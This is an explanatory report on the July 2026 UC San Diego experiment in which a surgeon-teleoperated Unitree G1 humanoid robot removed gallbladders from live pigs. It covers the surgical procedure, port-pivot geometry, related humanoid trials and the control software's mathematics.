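# The July 2026 gallbladder operations on live pigs by surgeon-controlled humanoid robots

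## Keyhole gallbladder surgery, surgical robots and humanoid robots

On 8 July 2026 a team of engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that it had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using a humanoid robot to hold and move the instruments. The robot, which the team nicknamed Surgie, was a Unitree G1, a commercially available general-purpose machine made in China. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* called the work a world first. A surgeon at a console beside the operating table controlled the robot's every movement, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. For most of both operations, a human assistant at the bedside held the camera and kept tissue out of the way. The team completed both operations without abandoning the robot.

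### The operation, step by step

The gallbladder is a sac, up to 10 cm long, that stores bile on the underside of the liver. A short tube called the cystic duct joins it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, and the small cystic artery supplies it with blood. To remove the gallbladder (a cholecystectomy), a surgeon must cut the cystic duct and artery without cutting anything else important, then peel the sac off the liver. Since the early 1990s surgeons have mostly done this by laparoscopic or "keyhole" surgery, working through small cuts with long instruments and a camera, according to the clinical reference work StatPearls (2026). The most common reason for the operation is a painful or inflamed gallbladder, usually with stones in it.

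The surgeon first makes a small cut near the navel and inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to a pressure of about 15 mm of mercury, which lifts the abdominal wall and makes room to work. The surgeon then inserts four tubes, called ports or trocars, through the wall, and every instrument passes through one of them. The camera usually goes in at the navel, one port sits just below the breastbone, and two more sit under the ribs on the right side. Staff tilt the table to raise the patient's head and right side so that the other organs slide away from the gallbladder.

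The next step is retraction, which means holding tissue under tension so that the surgeon can see and cut it. Majumder, Altieri and Brunt (2020) describe in *How do I do it* how they do this at Washington University in St. Louis. A grasper through the outermost port takes the far end of the gallbladder and pushes it up over the liver, and the assistant can mostly just keep it there. A second grasper pulls the neck of the gallbladder outwards and down. Together, the graspers spread open the hepatocystic triangle, a small area bounded by the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct (which drains the liver) and the edge of the liver. The cystic artery normally runs through this triangle, buried in fat.

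The surgeon slits the thin membrane along both edges of the gallbladder and clears the triangle, partly by pushing tissue aside with a blunt tip and partly with sparing use of electric cautery. The aim is the critical view of safety, which has three conditions:

- The triangle is clear of all fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lowest third of the gallbladder is off the liver, so that the surface behind it is visible.
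- Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

Majumder and colleagues advise stopping at this point so that the surgeon and assistant can both confirm what they are looking at before anyone clips or cuts. The anatomy here varies a good deal. The ducts can join in unusual places, and the right hepatic artery, which supplies part of the liver, can be mistaken for the cystic artery.

The surgeon then clips and cuts the artery and the duct. The St. Louis surgeons put two clips on the side of the artery that stays in the body and one on the side that comes out, leaving a small cuff of tissue beyond the clips so that they do not slip off. Before cutting the duct, they also inject dye into it and X-ray the bile ducts, which many other surgeons do only when they have a specific concern.

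The surgeon then frees the gallbladder from the liver, working from the neck towards the far end, often with a hook-shaped cautery tool, and tries to stay in the thin layer between the two organs. Cutting into the liver causes bleeding and may leak bile from a small duct near the surface. If the surgeon punctures the gallbladder instead, bile and stones spill out, which makes the rest of the dissection harder but should do no lasting harm if they are all cleaned up. Before cutting the last strand of attachment, the surgeon uses it to lift the liver and checks the raw surface for bleeding. StatPearls adds a second check after the gallbladder is detached, which is to lower the gas pressure to 8 mm of mercury for about two minutes, because the higher pressure can hold a leaking vein shut. The surgeon removes the gallbladder in a bag through one of the larger port sites.

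### Why it serves as a test, and how far

Michael Yip, an engineer and senior author on the pig study, told Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*, that everybody in general surgery trains on gallbladder removal and that it is a good measure of how well someone operates. The operation is common, with estimates of the number done in the United States each year ranging from 300,000 in StatPearls to 750,000 in Majumder and colleagues' article. Retraction needs a steady pull and some strength, while clearing the triangle needs small, accurate strokes next to structures that must stay whole. The critical view also gives observers a definite point on the video at which to judge whether the dissection was good enough.

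Yip also said that the operation is hard because it needs instruments with wrists at the tip, but this is less convincing. StatPearls lists ordinary equipment: graspers, a dissector, a clip applier and a cautery hook. Surgeons remove gallbladders with straight, rigid tools every day. Wrists help most with jobs such as suturing, and in a routine case the surgeon closes the duct and artery with clips and sews nothing inside the abdomen. The operation also stays in one corner of the abdomen. Completing it is a real test of a robot's ability to dissect, but shows little about its ability to stitch or work over a wide area.

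Majumder and colleagues report complications, including bleeding, infection and bile leaks, in about 6 to 8% of these operations. Surgeons most fear injury to the main bile duct, which typically happens when a surgeon mistakes it for the cystic duct. This injury can turn an outpatient procedure into a series of operations, and it raises the risk of death. Majumder and colleagues put its rate at 0.2 to 0.4%, while StatPearls puts it at about 0.6%, with 0.13% of patients needing reconstructive surgery. Majumder and colleagues write that the injury has become less frequent, but StatPearls reports that the rate has barely changed in thirty years.

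Rates that low limit what any small experiment can establish. If a new way of operating injured the bile duct in 6% of cases, ten times the StatPearls figure, there would still be about an 88% chance of two operations without such an injury.

### The pivot at the port

Keyhole surgery spares the patient a long wound but makes the surgeon's work awkward, mostly because each instrument has to pass through a port in the abdominal wall. A free instrument can move in six ways, shifting along three axes and turning about each of them. An instrument in a port cannot shift sideways where it passes through the wall, which removes two of the six. It can still tilt up and down, tilt left and right, spin about its own length, and slide in and out, and its jaws can open and close.

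The hole also acts as a fulcrum, so when the surgeon's hand moves left, the instrument's tip moves right. The deeper the instrument is, the farther the tip moves for a given hand movement. With half the shaft inside the body, the tip moves as far as the hand, and with two thirds inside, it moves twice as far. Surgeons learn to allow for both effects.

Engineers call the point about which the shaft must turn the remote centre of motion, or RCM. "Remote" because the robot has no joint there. The motors sit well outside the body, and yet the shaft has to swing as if on a hinge in the patient's abdominal wall. When the hinge is in the wrong place, the shaft drags on the wound. The geometry is simple. If the robot pivots about a point a distance *D* along the shaft from the true incision, and tilts the shaft by an angle *θ*, then the shaft moves sideways at the incision by

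*D* sin *θ*.

If the pivot is 20 mm out of place, a tilt of 30 degrees pushes the abdominal wall 10 mm to one side. In *Sensorless Remote Center of Motion Misalignment Estimation*, Yang, Al-Zogbi and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting forces using a robot arm, a port set through a three-layer silicone model of tissue, and a force sensor underneath. Errors of more than 20 mm produced forces that could damage tissue. Silicone only approximates real tissue, so 20 mm should not be treated as a safety limit. Errors do arise in practice, because staff place the ports by hand and the patient's breathing moves the abdominal wall after alignment.

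*New remote centre of motion mechanism for robot-assisted minimally invasive surgery* describes the two main ways of keeping the pivot in place as physical and virtual. The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical and the usual standard of comparison for surgical robots, uses the physical method. The linkage of each arm is shaped so that the shaft always passes through one fixed point in space, whatever the motors do. The operating team uses a mark on the port to position the arm so that this point lies in the abdominal wall. In the virtual method, the arm is free to move anywhere, and software continuously calculates joint positions that keep the shaft passing through the port. This works with almost any robot arm, but nothing physically stops the shaft from straying if the calculation or the measured position of the port is wrong.

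A human surgeon with a hand-held instrument has no linkage either, and keeps the pivot in place by skill, guided by the feel of the abdominal wall. A humanoid robot holding the same instrument also lacks a linkage, so the San Diego team had to use software to fix the pivot.

### What a surgical robot adds

*Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research* (D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) calls the da Vinci a tele-manipulator. The surgeon sits at a console, looks into a viewer and moves a pair of handles, and robotic arms at the patient's side move the instruments to match. Much university research uses the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), which is retired first-generation da Vinci hardware with new electronics that let researchers read and control every part of it. The San Diego team behind the pig study compared its humanoid with a dVRK in one set of trials and with a current commercial model,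 the da Vinci Xi, in another.

A computer between the surgeon's hand and the instrument can undo the lever effect, so that the tip goes the way the hand goes. It can also filter out tremor and scale movements down. *Rate of Orientation Change as a New Metric* (2017), a needle-driving experiment, copied the da Vinci's "fine" setting, so that moving a handle 3 cm moved the instrument 1 cm. The viewer shows each eye a separate picture, which gives the surgeon a sense of depth that an ordinary flat monitor does not.

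The instruments have small motor-driven wrists near the tip. These add two ways of moving to the four that the port allows, restoring the full six, so the surgeon can again place the jaws at a chosen spot and point them in a chosen direction. Wrists can also work without motors. *Robot-like dexterity without computers and motors* (Anderson, Lathrop and Webster, 2016) reviews hand-held wristed instruments, in which cables or rods carry the handle's movement down the shaft to a joint at the end. In one common design, the user tilts the handle to bend the tip. The user has to do this while also swinging the whole shaft about the port, and some designers complain that the wide sweeps required press the shaft against the abdominal wall. Anderson and colleagues found no consensus on which design is easiest to use. The humanoid in San Diego held manual wristed instruments of the tilting-handle kind.

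A surgeon holding a laparoscopic tool feels part of the tissue's resistance through the shaft, but a surgeon at a robot's console has to judge by eye how hard an instrument is pulling. The needle-driving researchers noted in 2017 that the clinical da Vinci returned none of this force to the hand, and Shaikh, Fitschen and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Robotic Surgery*, still list the lack of accurate force feedback among the limits of surgical robots.

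All of this is teleoperation, meaning that a person at a separate console controls the robot's movements, whether from the same room or from another continent. An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own movements, with or without a person supervising. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* describes a robot called STAR stitching pig intestine this way. Headlines blur the difference. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) is accurate only if "perform" covers what a da Vinci does, and few people would say that a da Vinci performs surgery.

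### Why use a robot shaped like a person

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, in roughly human proportions. A general-purpose humanoid is not designed for one particular job. Its tasks depend on its software and on what people put in its hands.

The argument for a humanoid shape is that hospitals, like warehouses and kitchens, have doors, tables and tools sized for people, so a machine with a similar body should be able to use them as they are. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) applies this argument to operating rooms, where a humanoid could in principle use conventional laparoscopic instruments and work without the infrastructure that a dedicated system needs. In UC San Diego's *the robot will see you now*, Yip focuses more on cost, arguing that nobody can justify buying a special-purpose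 robot for every new task, so a general-purpose one makes more sense in the long run.

Part of this case is overstated. The university's announcement contrasts humanoids with specialised surgical robots "that can only perform one function", which is true of the da Vinci only if all keyhole surgery counts as one function. D'Ettorre and colleagues list urology, gynaecology, general surgery, chest surgery and operations through the mouth among its uses. A da Vinci cannot fetch an instrument or clean the room afterwards, jobs that the San Diego researchers would like a humanoid to take on. The team had to build adapters before the humanoid could hold a surgeon's tools.

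The G1 is shaped like a person but is smaller. Yip told Oitzman that its short reach was probably the main limitation, since operating with manual tools often means stretching across the patient and around a colleague. Yip called a humanoid a good platform for many things "but an expert at nothing", and expected it to be less accurate than a da Vinci.

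## Who ran the pig experiment, and other tests of humanoid robots in medicine

Six engineers and four surgeons, all at UC San Diego, wrote the pig study, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, the idea came from Michael Yip and two of the surgeons, Shanglei Liu and Ryan Broderick. The first author, Zekai Liang, works in Yip's robotics laboratory and developed the methods with Yip and Peihan Zhang. Liang and Yip designed the study with Nikita Thareja, a surgical resident (a qualified doctor still in training), and Liang and Thareja analysed the data.

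Liu is a colorectal surgeon and assistant professor. Broderick is an associate professor and interim director of the Center for the Future of Surgery, the university's surgical training and research laboratory. Staff there arranged the space for the experiment. The fourth surgeon, Garth Jacobsen, heads the division of minimally invasive surgery, according to the American College of Surgeons. The university's animal care committee approved the work, and a veterinarian anaesthetised and monitored the pigs.

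Accounts differ on who controlled the robot. Liang and colleagues write that a single senior surgeon did all the console work in both operations, but don't name the surgeon. UC San Diego named Liu in its announcement as the person who teleoperated the robot "during the study", but a photograph there shows Broderick at the console during a gallbladder removal. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, also names Broderick as the operating surgeon. Broderick is more likely to have been the surgeon, and Liu may have controlled the robot in other parts of the study.

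Three of the authors declared outside interests. Yip co-founded Channel Robotics, sits on its board and runs a consulting business. Broderick is a consultant to Stryker, Johnson & Johnson MedTech and Distalmotion, which makes a surgical robot. Liu is principal investigator of the Alume Trial at the university. No author declared a tie to Unitree or to LivsMed, which makes the hand-held instruments. The press coverage reflects a more ordinary interest, since most of the surgeons' praise for the robot comes from the people who thought of using it. Broderick, for example, told ABC News that "as a proof of concept, it absolutely worked".

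### Mannequins

Yip's laboratory had been working with the G1 for some time before the pig study. *Humanoids in Hospitals*, which Atar, Liang and colleagues posted in March 2025, describes tests of the robot on seven medical tasks using mannequins and models of tissue. Four of its authors, including Yip, later worked on the pig study. The operators, none of whom was a clinician, wore motion trackers that guided the robot's arms. Cameras tracked the operator's fingers, and software chose the closest match from a set of stored grips for the robot's fingered hands. For tasks that involved pressing on a body, the operator could switch to a mode in which the arm gave way slightly when it met resistance.

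| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Listening to the heart with a stethoscope | About 6 seconds to move to each new position, but the robot's own vibrations partly masked the sounds |
| Feeling a baby's position through the mother's abdomen | The robot went through all four standard hand positions, but sensed pressure too poorly to match a clinician |
| Squeezing air into the lungs with a bag and mask | 87% of breaths within the target volume when the robot worked alone, 93% when a person held the mask |
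| Putting a breathing tube down the throat | The robot placed the tube, but only after a person helped to pull the airway open |
| Cutting into the windpipe through the neck | Ten attempts: three full cuts, four cuts that were too short, three with unintended damage |
| Injecting into a vessel under ultrasound guidance | Twenty attempts: nine direct hits, five hits after adjustment, six misses |
| Passing a needle and thread through a pad | Sixteen attempts: seven successes |

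The bag and mask gave the best result, and Atar and colleagues conclude that the robot ventilates more consistently than people do. They compared it with only three people, who got 93%, 80% and 53% of breaths into the target range, so the best of them did as well as the robot at its best. The robot got its higher score only when a person held the mask. Keeping the mask sealed against the face is the hard part, and under clinical guidance, the more experienced of two rescuers does it.

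The G1 was too weak to open the airway for a breathing tube, which takes about 44 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 4.5 kg weight. In the windpipe task, the robot could get the tip of the tube into an opening in about 18 seconds, but it lacked the strength and dexterity to push the tube all the way in.

For the injections, Atar and colleagues compared their 70% success rate with 90% for experienced anaesthetists and 36% for untrained medical students, figures taken from other researchers' studies. The comparison is rough at best, because the anaesthetists were looking for difficult leg veins in children, while the robot's operator was aiming at a vessel in a block of artificial tissue.

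Half of the sixteen stitching attempts failed as the needle went in, mainly because it twisted inside the pad where the operator could not see it well. The humanoid succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 86% in earlier work for a purpose-built system with a mechanical needle guide. For the later pig operations, the team chose gallbladder removal, which normally uses clips instead of stitches, and so avoided one of the robot's clearest weaknesses.

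### A training box, and the nine months

The same laboratory then turned to keyhole instruments. *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, October 2025) described the first version of the system that later operated on the pigs. The team built a mount that fixed a hand-held wristed instrument to each of the robot's hands, so the robot no longer had to grip the tool with its fingers. A small motor opened and closed the instrument's jaws. The operator controlled the robot with a pair of handles from a da Vinci Research Kit.

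Two surgeons and twelve novices tried the system by moving rubber rings between pegs in a training box. Nobody operated on tissue, although the paper's subtitle is *Humanoid Robots Performing Surgery via Teleoperated Handheld Laparoscopy*. Liu was the only surgeon among the authors at this stage.

Liu told Cockerill that the project took nine months from conception to surgery, while the first robotic surgery platform took several decades to reach live pigs. Liu expected perfecting the technique to go "exponentially faster" too.

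There is no particular reason to doubt the nine months, but the comparison favors the new project, because the people who built the first surgical robots had few existing parts to borrow. The pig study's team could buy its robot, instruments and headset. It took the console handles from existing da Vinci hardware, and it had already controlled a G1 in the mannequin work. *LapSurgie* also cites a 2021 paper in which Yip, Florian Richter (who also co-wrote the pig study) and others reported a live operation with the research kit. The fast start doesn't show how long it will take to make the robot stronger, sterile and reliable. The American College of Surgeons reports that the investigators expect clinical use to be years away.

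### A cadaver

A separate group, at Johns Hopkins University and the chipmaker Nvidia, tested a G1 on a human cadaver in research published in February 2026 (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*). The robot had a more modest job than in the San Diego team's experiment. A surgeon with more than 15 years' experience of sinus surgery operated by hand on the sphenoid sinus, an air space deep behind the nose, while the robot held the endoscope, the thin camera that let the surgeon see inside.

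The team fastened the robot to a chair so that only its upper body could move, and attached the endoscope rigidly to its right arm. A trained researcher wearing a mixed-reality headset moved the arm with hand controllers while watching the same endoscope picture as the surgeon. The two had practised beforehand. They first had to agree on how to give directions, because surgeons give them relative to the patient.

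The surgeon finished the operation with the robot holding the camera throughout. The picture didn't drift or shake while the surgeon removed tissue. In an interview afterwards, the surgeon called the robot's performance "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's.

The main problem was that the endoscope at times pressed on the surrounding tissue hard enough for the effect to be visible in the picture. The surgeon said that this would put a living patient at risk. The researcher at the controls could not feel the pressure, as a human assistant would, because the system sent no force back to the operator's hands. Cho and colleagues leave open whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience was the main cause.

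The robot also obstructed the surgeon's instruments by holding the endoscope in the middle of the narrow passage through the nose. An assistant usually keeps it at the edge to leave room for them. Cho and colleagues suspect that a different mount or angle of approach would partly solve this. The surgeon's first demand for any future version was a safe way to stop, with a warning before a fault and a controlled withdrawal from the patient.

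These findings come from one cadaver and one surgeon's opinion, with no measurements of force or accuracy. A cadaver also does not breathe or bleed. The finding about force is still useful evidence for the pig experiment, because it concerns the same model of robot and comes from people who were not involved in the San Diego project.

### Live pigs, and what followed

In San Diego, the robot and the person switched roles, with the robot doing most of the cutting and a person usually holding the camera. Liang and colleagues also used a second humanoid to hold the camera and retract tissue, but only briefly in the first operation.

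UC San Diego announced that a robot with a human assistant did one operation and "two humanoid robots working side by side" did the other. ABC News and the American College of Surgeons repeated this. The paper gives a different, more specific account, which is probably right. In that case, no pair of robots completed an operation together.

The humanoid tests after July 2026 dealt with the work around an operation. *RoboAssist* (September 2026) used an autonomous G1 to assist a surgeon. The robot carried items such as syringes, gauze, drapes and surgical instruments from a sterile table to a handover table, and helped at the operating table. One AI model handled speech, another recognised the items on the table, a third chose the next action, and a separate system trained for manipulation moved the arms and hands. Other software controlled how the robot moved near the surgeon and handed over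 items, and a further layer supervised the whole body and had the most power to intervene.

*ActOR* (November 2026) also tested an autonomous humanoid on support tasks, this time in a mock operating room. The robot carried out its tasks and adapted to changes around it. The paper concludes that such work is feasible.

These later tests fit what many specialists already had in mind. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), published in March, four months before the pig study, suggested that humanoids could assist by moving equipment, helping to position patients and preparing the room between cases, while specialised robots did the surgery. Cho and colleagues' surgeon was also keen on a robot that could hand over instruments. Yip's team shares this interest in assistants but has also tested whether a humanoid can do the harder job of holding the instruments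 that cut.

### What was new

Three of these papers claim different firsts in surgery, and the claims do not conflict. *LapSurgie* claims the first system for keyhole surgery by a remotely controlled humanoid. Cho and colleagues claim the first humanoid to give a surgeon useful help through a procedure. Liang and colleagues claim the first use of a humanoid surgical system to perform standard keyhole gallbladder removals in living animals.

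The claim that the pig operations were a first looks sound, though nobody can rule out an unpublished earlier attempt. Cho and colleagues, who had no reason to help the San Diego team, wrote in February 2026 that no humanoid had yet performed an operation.

The July operations were new in that a humanoid robot carried out the main steps of a complete operation on a living animal. Under the surgeon's control, it exposed the cystic duct and artery, reached the critical view of safety and freed the gallbladder from the liver. Surgeons made the cuts in the abdomen and placed the ports, and an assistant adjusted the instruments and cleaned the camera. No clip applier would fit the robot, so people moved one of its arms out of the way and closed the duct and artery with ordinary laparoscopic tools. This is one of the steps in which a mistake can do most harm, so "the robot removed the gallbladder"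 is fair shorthand but an incomplete account.

The G1, with its mounts, worked with tools designed for a human hand, which was also unusual. Engineers had already used general-purpose robot arms for keyhole surgery, with software to fix the pivot at the port, but Liang and colleagues point out that those arms held instruments made for robots.

Surgeons have long used the da Vinci robot routinely, and humanoid robots had also been tried in health care before the pig operations. Atar and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a remotely controlled humanoid took part in group therapy for older people with dementia.

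Surgeons had also operated on patients in other places long before the pig experiment, although Fox News headlined its report *Humanoid robot surgeons perform first-ever remote surgery, raising AI privacy concerns*. *LapSurgie* cites a 2005 report on a robotic service that provided keyhole surgery to a rural community from a distance, and a 2022 review, co-written by Yip, of remote operations on people. In the pig experiment, the surgeon in San Diego sat beside the operating table, so the operations were remote only in the sense that a da Vinci operation is.

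The headline of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, is wrong. A surgeon was at the console and another doctor was at the bedside, and according to the article's subheading, skilled surgeons controlled the robots. Autonomous surgery would not have been new either, since the robot STAR had already stitched pig intestine.

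## How the surgeon's hand movements reached the instrument tips

To move the tip of the right-hand instrument 7.5 mm to the left, for example, the surgeon at the San Diego console moved a handle to the left while watching the tip in a headset. A computer read the movement, calculated where the robot's wrist had to be to put the tip in the new place, and moved the arm there. The wrist went to the right because the instrument's shaft pivoted at the port. The instrument was designed for a human hand, and its own cables and pulleys transmitted the tilt of its handle to the tip.

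### The console

The console consisted of two hand controllers, a foot pedal, a headset and a control computer on a light, movable platform. The controllers came from the da Vinci Research Kit. According to *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), a standard kit also includes two robotic arms for the patient's side, a stereo viewer and a tray of foot pedals. The San Diego team replaced the arms with the humanoid and the viewer with the headset.

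Each controller is a small jointed arm with a grip at its free end. *A Convex Optimization-based Dynamic Model Identification Package* (2019) describes its seven joints. The first three let the hand move up and down, sideways, and forwards and back. The other four form a gimbal that lets the hand turn in any direction. A three-axis gimbal can jam when two axes line up, and the fourth axis prevents this. The computer calculates the position and direction of the surgeon's hand from the joint angles. The surgeon closes the instrument's jaws by pinching the grip.

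For the earlier mannequin tests, Atar and colleagues chose motion trackers over these controllers. They thought the controllers were more precise, but chose the trackers because a single pinching movement could not control all the grips of a fingered robot hand. A pinch was enough for the pig operations because a keyhole instrument has one pair of jaws.

The foot pedal worked as a clutch. A surgeon's hand soon reaches the edge of its comfortable range, and the clutch lets the surgeon bring it back without moving the instrument, much as a person lifts a computer mouse and puts it down again in the middle of the desk. Atar and colleagues set out the method for their own system. When the operator presses the pedal, the software saves the position of the operator's hand and the position of the robot's. After the operator releases it, the software applies only the change since then:

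new robot position = saved robot position + (current hand position − saved hand position)

It treats rotation the same way. The robot therefore follows the hand's movements, wherever the hand is. Liang and colleagues' *LapSurgie* paper adds that the keyhole system also scaled the surgeon's movements. The worked example here assumes a one-to-one scale to keep the arithmetic simple.

The surgeon saw the operation through a commercial headset, the GOOVIS G3 Max. Like the da Vinci's viewer, it showed each eye a separate picture, which came from a stereo laparoscopic camera.

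The console and the robot communicated through ROS2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System), a free set of software tools that lets programs on different computers exchange messages. One program publishes the hand controller's position on a named channel, and the programs that control the robot subscribe to that channel. Each stage adds some delay, which the team measured in bench tests. Zekai Liang published the control software as *Laparoscopic Humanoid Code* in December 2025, about six months before the paper came out, so other engineers can inspect it.

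### The robot

UC San Diego announced that the robots "are 5 feet tall and weigh 60 pounds", while some other reports described them as shorter and heavier. Unitree, the manufacturer, gives the G1's height as 1.32 m (4 feet 4 inches) and its weight as about 35 kg (77 pounds) with the battery. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) rounds the height to 130 cm and gives the same weight. The university's figures are therefore about 20 cm too high and 8 kg too low.

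The pig study makes the gap between the robot's reach and an adult's look much larger than it is. It compares the "arm span" of about 0.45 m that Unitree lists with 1.6 to 1.8 m for an adult. An adult's arm span is measured from fingertip to fingertip, but Unitree's figure can't be, because the G1's body alone is 0.45 m wide. In *Humanoids for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), all seven of whom also worked on the pig study, give 0.45 m as the length of one arm, which is the only reading that makes sense. With both arms stretched out, the robot would measure more than a metre across, though its arms are still short for work at an operating table.

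The number of joints in a robot's arm matters as much as the arm's length. An arm needs at least six joints to put the hand in any position and turn it in any direction. The basic G1 has five per arm, but Unitree sells an education and research version with two optional extra wrist joints, which Zhang and colleagues list as having seven per arm. The seventh joint lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, another Unitree humanoid with four joints per arm could reach hardly any of the instrument positions needed to remove a gallbladder.

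Unitree rates the research version's arm for a load of about 3 kg, but warns that this varies greatly with how far the arm is extended. That load weighs about 29 newtons, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the G1 could not supply the 44 newtons needed to open a patient's airway. The robot also has a depth camera, a laser scanner, air-cooled motors and a battery that lasts about two hours.

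### The instrument and its mount

The instruments were LivsMed's ArtiSential forceps. *Early experience with the ARTISENTIAL® articulated instruments in laparoscopic low anterior resection* describes the range as single-use, with a two-jointed tip on an 8 mm-thick shaft. The team put three 5 mm ports and one 12 mm port into each pig, so at least one of the robot's two instruments was probably a slimmer model.

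The handle looks like a pistol grip. The user puts the thumb and a finger through two rings and pinches to close the jaws, according to *ArtiSential® Articulated Wrist-Like Instruments and Their First Application*.

*Surgeon-Powered Robotics in Thoracic Surgery* reports that when the surgeon's wrist tilts to the left, the tip of the instrument also bends to the left, but when the whole arm moves to the left, the tip moves to the right. This reversal must still occur, because the shaft is a rigid rod passing through a hole. *Early experience*, another account by surgeons who have used these instruments, reports instead that the design "basically eliminates the fulcrum effect", the reversal of movement at the port. A surgeon using the instrument by hand has to manage the direct and reversed movements together, but in the San Diego system the computer did this.

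The mount on each of the robot's hands held the instrument by its grip and left the joints between the grip and the shaft free to bend. The instruments needed no modification. A servo, a motor that turns to a commanded angle, worked the jaws by moving two artificial fingers in the instrument's rings. The surgeon's pinch set the jaw opening from 0 to 45 degrees in the pig study, compared with 0 to 60 degrees in *LapSurgie*.

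A da Vinci instrument is driven by motors, and the computer tracks how far each one has turned, but the ArtiSential has no motors and gives the computer no readings. The robot holds only the grip, which is connected to the shaft by two hinges at right angles. The shaft points along the line from the joint at the handle, which the robot moves, to the port in the patient's body. The computer has to infer the rest of the instrument's shape from those two points and a few measured lengths.

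The port in the abdominal wall also physically held the shaft in place. The software planned every movement around the pivot, but when the robot tilted the grip to bend the tip, only the port stopped the shaft from turning with it. The team's bench tests used the same arrangement, with a training box in place of the abdominal wall.

### Working back from the tip to the wrist

It is easiest to begin with the question the other way round. If the computer knows where the robot is holding the handle, where is the tip? The shaft is straight and passes through the port, so

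x_tip = x_handle + (l₁ / l₀) (x_port − x_handle)

where:

- x_tip is the position of the instrument's tip
- x_handle is the position of the joint where the handle meets the shaft
- x_port is the position of the port
- l₀ is the distance from that joint to the port
- l₁ is the distance from that joint to the tip.

The instrument tip lies on the straight line that runs from the handle through the port, one shaft length from the handle.

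Take an instrument with l₁ = 35 cm and l₀ = 20 cm, so that 15 cm of it is inside the body. These lengths are assumptions for the sake of the example. The ratio l₁ / l₀ is then 1.75, and the equation becomes

x_tip = 1.75 x_port − 0.75 x_handle

The minus sign is the lever effect. If the handle moves 10 mm to the right, the tip moves 7.5 mm to the left.

The ratio changes as the instrument slides in and out. If the surgeon pushes it 6 cm deeper, l₀ falls to 14 cm, and the same 10 mm handle movement moves the tip 15 mm. Without correction, the instrument would feel twice as sensitive. Liang and colleagues describe l₀ as a length measured directly on the tool, but any one measurement is correct at only one depth, so the working software presumably updates it.

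The direction of the tip depends on the bend at the handle. The computer describes this bend with two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, one for each hinge. The tip has two matching angles, θ₃ and θ₄, and the instrument's internal gearing fixes the relation between them:

θ₃ = *k*θ₁ and θ₄ = *k*θ₂, with *k* = 2

The tip bends twice as far as the handle, so a handle tilt of 20 degrees bends the tip by 40 degrees. The software limits each handle angle to 45 degrees, the instrument's mechanical limit, at which the tip is at a right angle to the shaft. The computer works out which way the jaws face by taking the direction of the grip, subtracting the two handle bends to get the direction of the shaft, and adding the doubled bends at the tip.

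The control problem is awkward because the tip's position and direction affect each other. In the example, suppose the robot moves the handle 10 mm to the right without turning it. The shaft swings by about 3 degrees, and its inner end points further left. The grip has not turned, so it is now tilted about 3 degrees to the right relative to the shaft, and the gearing bends the tip about 6 degrees to the right. The tip moves 7.5 mm to the left, as intended, but it also turns about 3 degrees to the right, which the surgeon did not ask for. To keep the tip facing the same way, the robot has to turn the grip about 1.5 degrees to the left during the movement.

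The computer has to make corrections like this in three dimensions, starting from the tip position that the surgeon wants. The team treated this as a least-squares problem. The software looks for the position and direction of the grip that make the following total as small as possible:

(*w*ₜ × position error)² + (direction error)² + (*w*ₐ × excess bend in θ₁)² + (*w*ₐ × excess bend in θ₂)²

The position error is the distance between the calculated tip position and the position the surgeon wants. The direction error is the angle the tip would still have to turn. The excess bend is how far a handle angle exceeds 45 degrees, or zero if it doesn't. The weights *w*ₜ and *w*ₐ set how much the position error and the excess bend count relative to the direction error.

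The software finds the grip's pose with a standard method, the trust-region reflective algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, replaces the equations with a simpler approximation that holds near that guess, and moves to a better guess within the range where the approximation seems reliable. It repeats these steps until it settles on a pose. The software then adds the fixed offset between the grip and the robot's wrist and calculates the arm's joint angles.

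Because the 45-degree limit is one term in a sum, the program can trade it against the others. If the surgeon asks for a tip pose that the instrument cannot reach, the software returns the best compromise, with the tip slightly out of place or turned slightly the wrong way, and the surgeon has to notice this in the picture. The calculation may also slow the work. In Liang and colleagues' first trials, the humanoid was slower than the research kit, which they attribute largely to the extra control scheme that hand-held tools require.

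### Finding the port, and losing it again

All of these equations contain x_port, which the robot cannot sense directly. The team measured it with ArUco markers, printed black-and-white squares that look like coarse QR codes. The pattern in each square identifies the marker. Because the marker's true size is known, a computer can calculate its distance and orientation from the positions of its four corners in a camera image.

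Before each operation, the team attached small boards with these markers to the ports, and the camera in the robot's head detected the markers. The software converted each port's position relative to the camera into a position relative to the robot's body, the frame of reference it used to calculate the arm's movements.

A sideways error in the measured port position causes a larger error in the calculated tip position. In the example, the equation multiplies x_port by 1.75, so a 2 mm sideways error puts the calculated tip position off by 3.5 mm. With the instrument 6 cm deeper, the same error would put it off by 5 mm. An error along the shaft matters much less, because the shaft still points the same way.

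A steady error of a few millimetres does little harm. The surgeon steers by the picture, and the clutch method passes on changes in position, so a constant offset mostly cancels out. An error that changes during the work causes more trouble, and breathing produces one because each breath moves the abdominal wall and the port with it. If the port moves 2 mm sideways while the robot holds the handle still, the real tip swings 3.5 mm in the same direction without any command from the surgeon. The liver and gallbladder also shift with breathing, so the target may move too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

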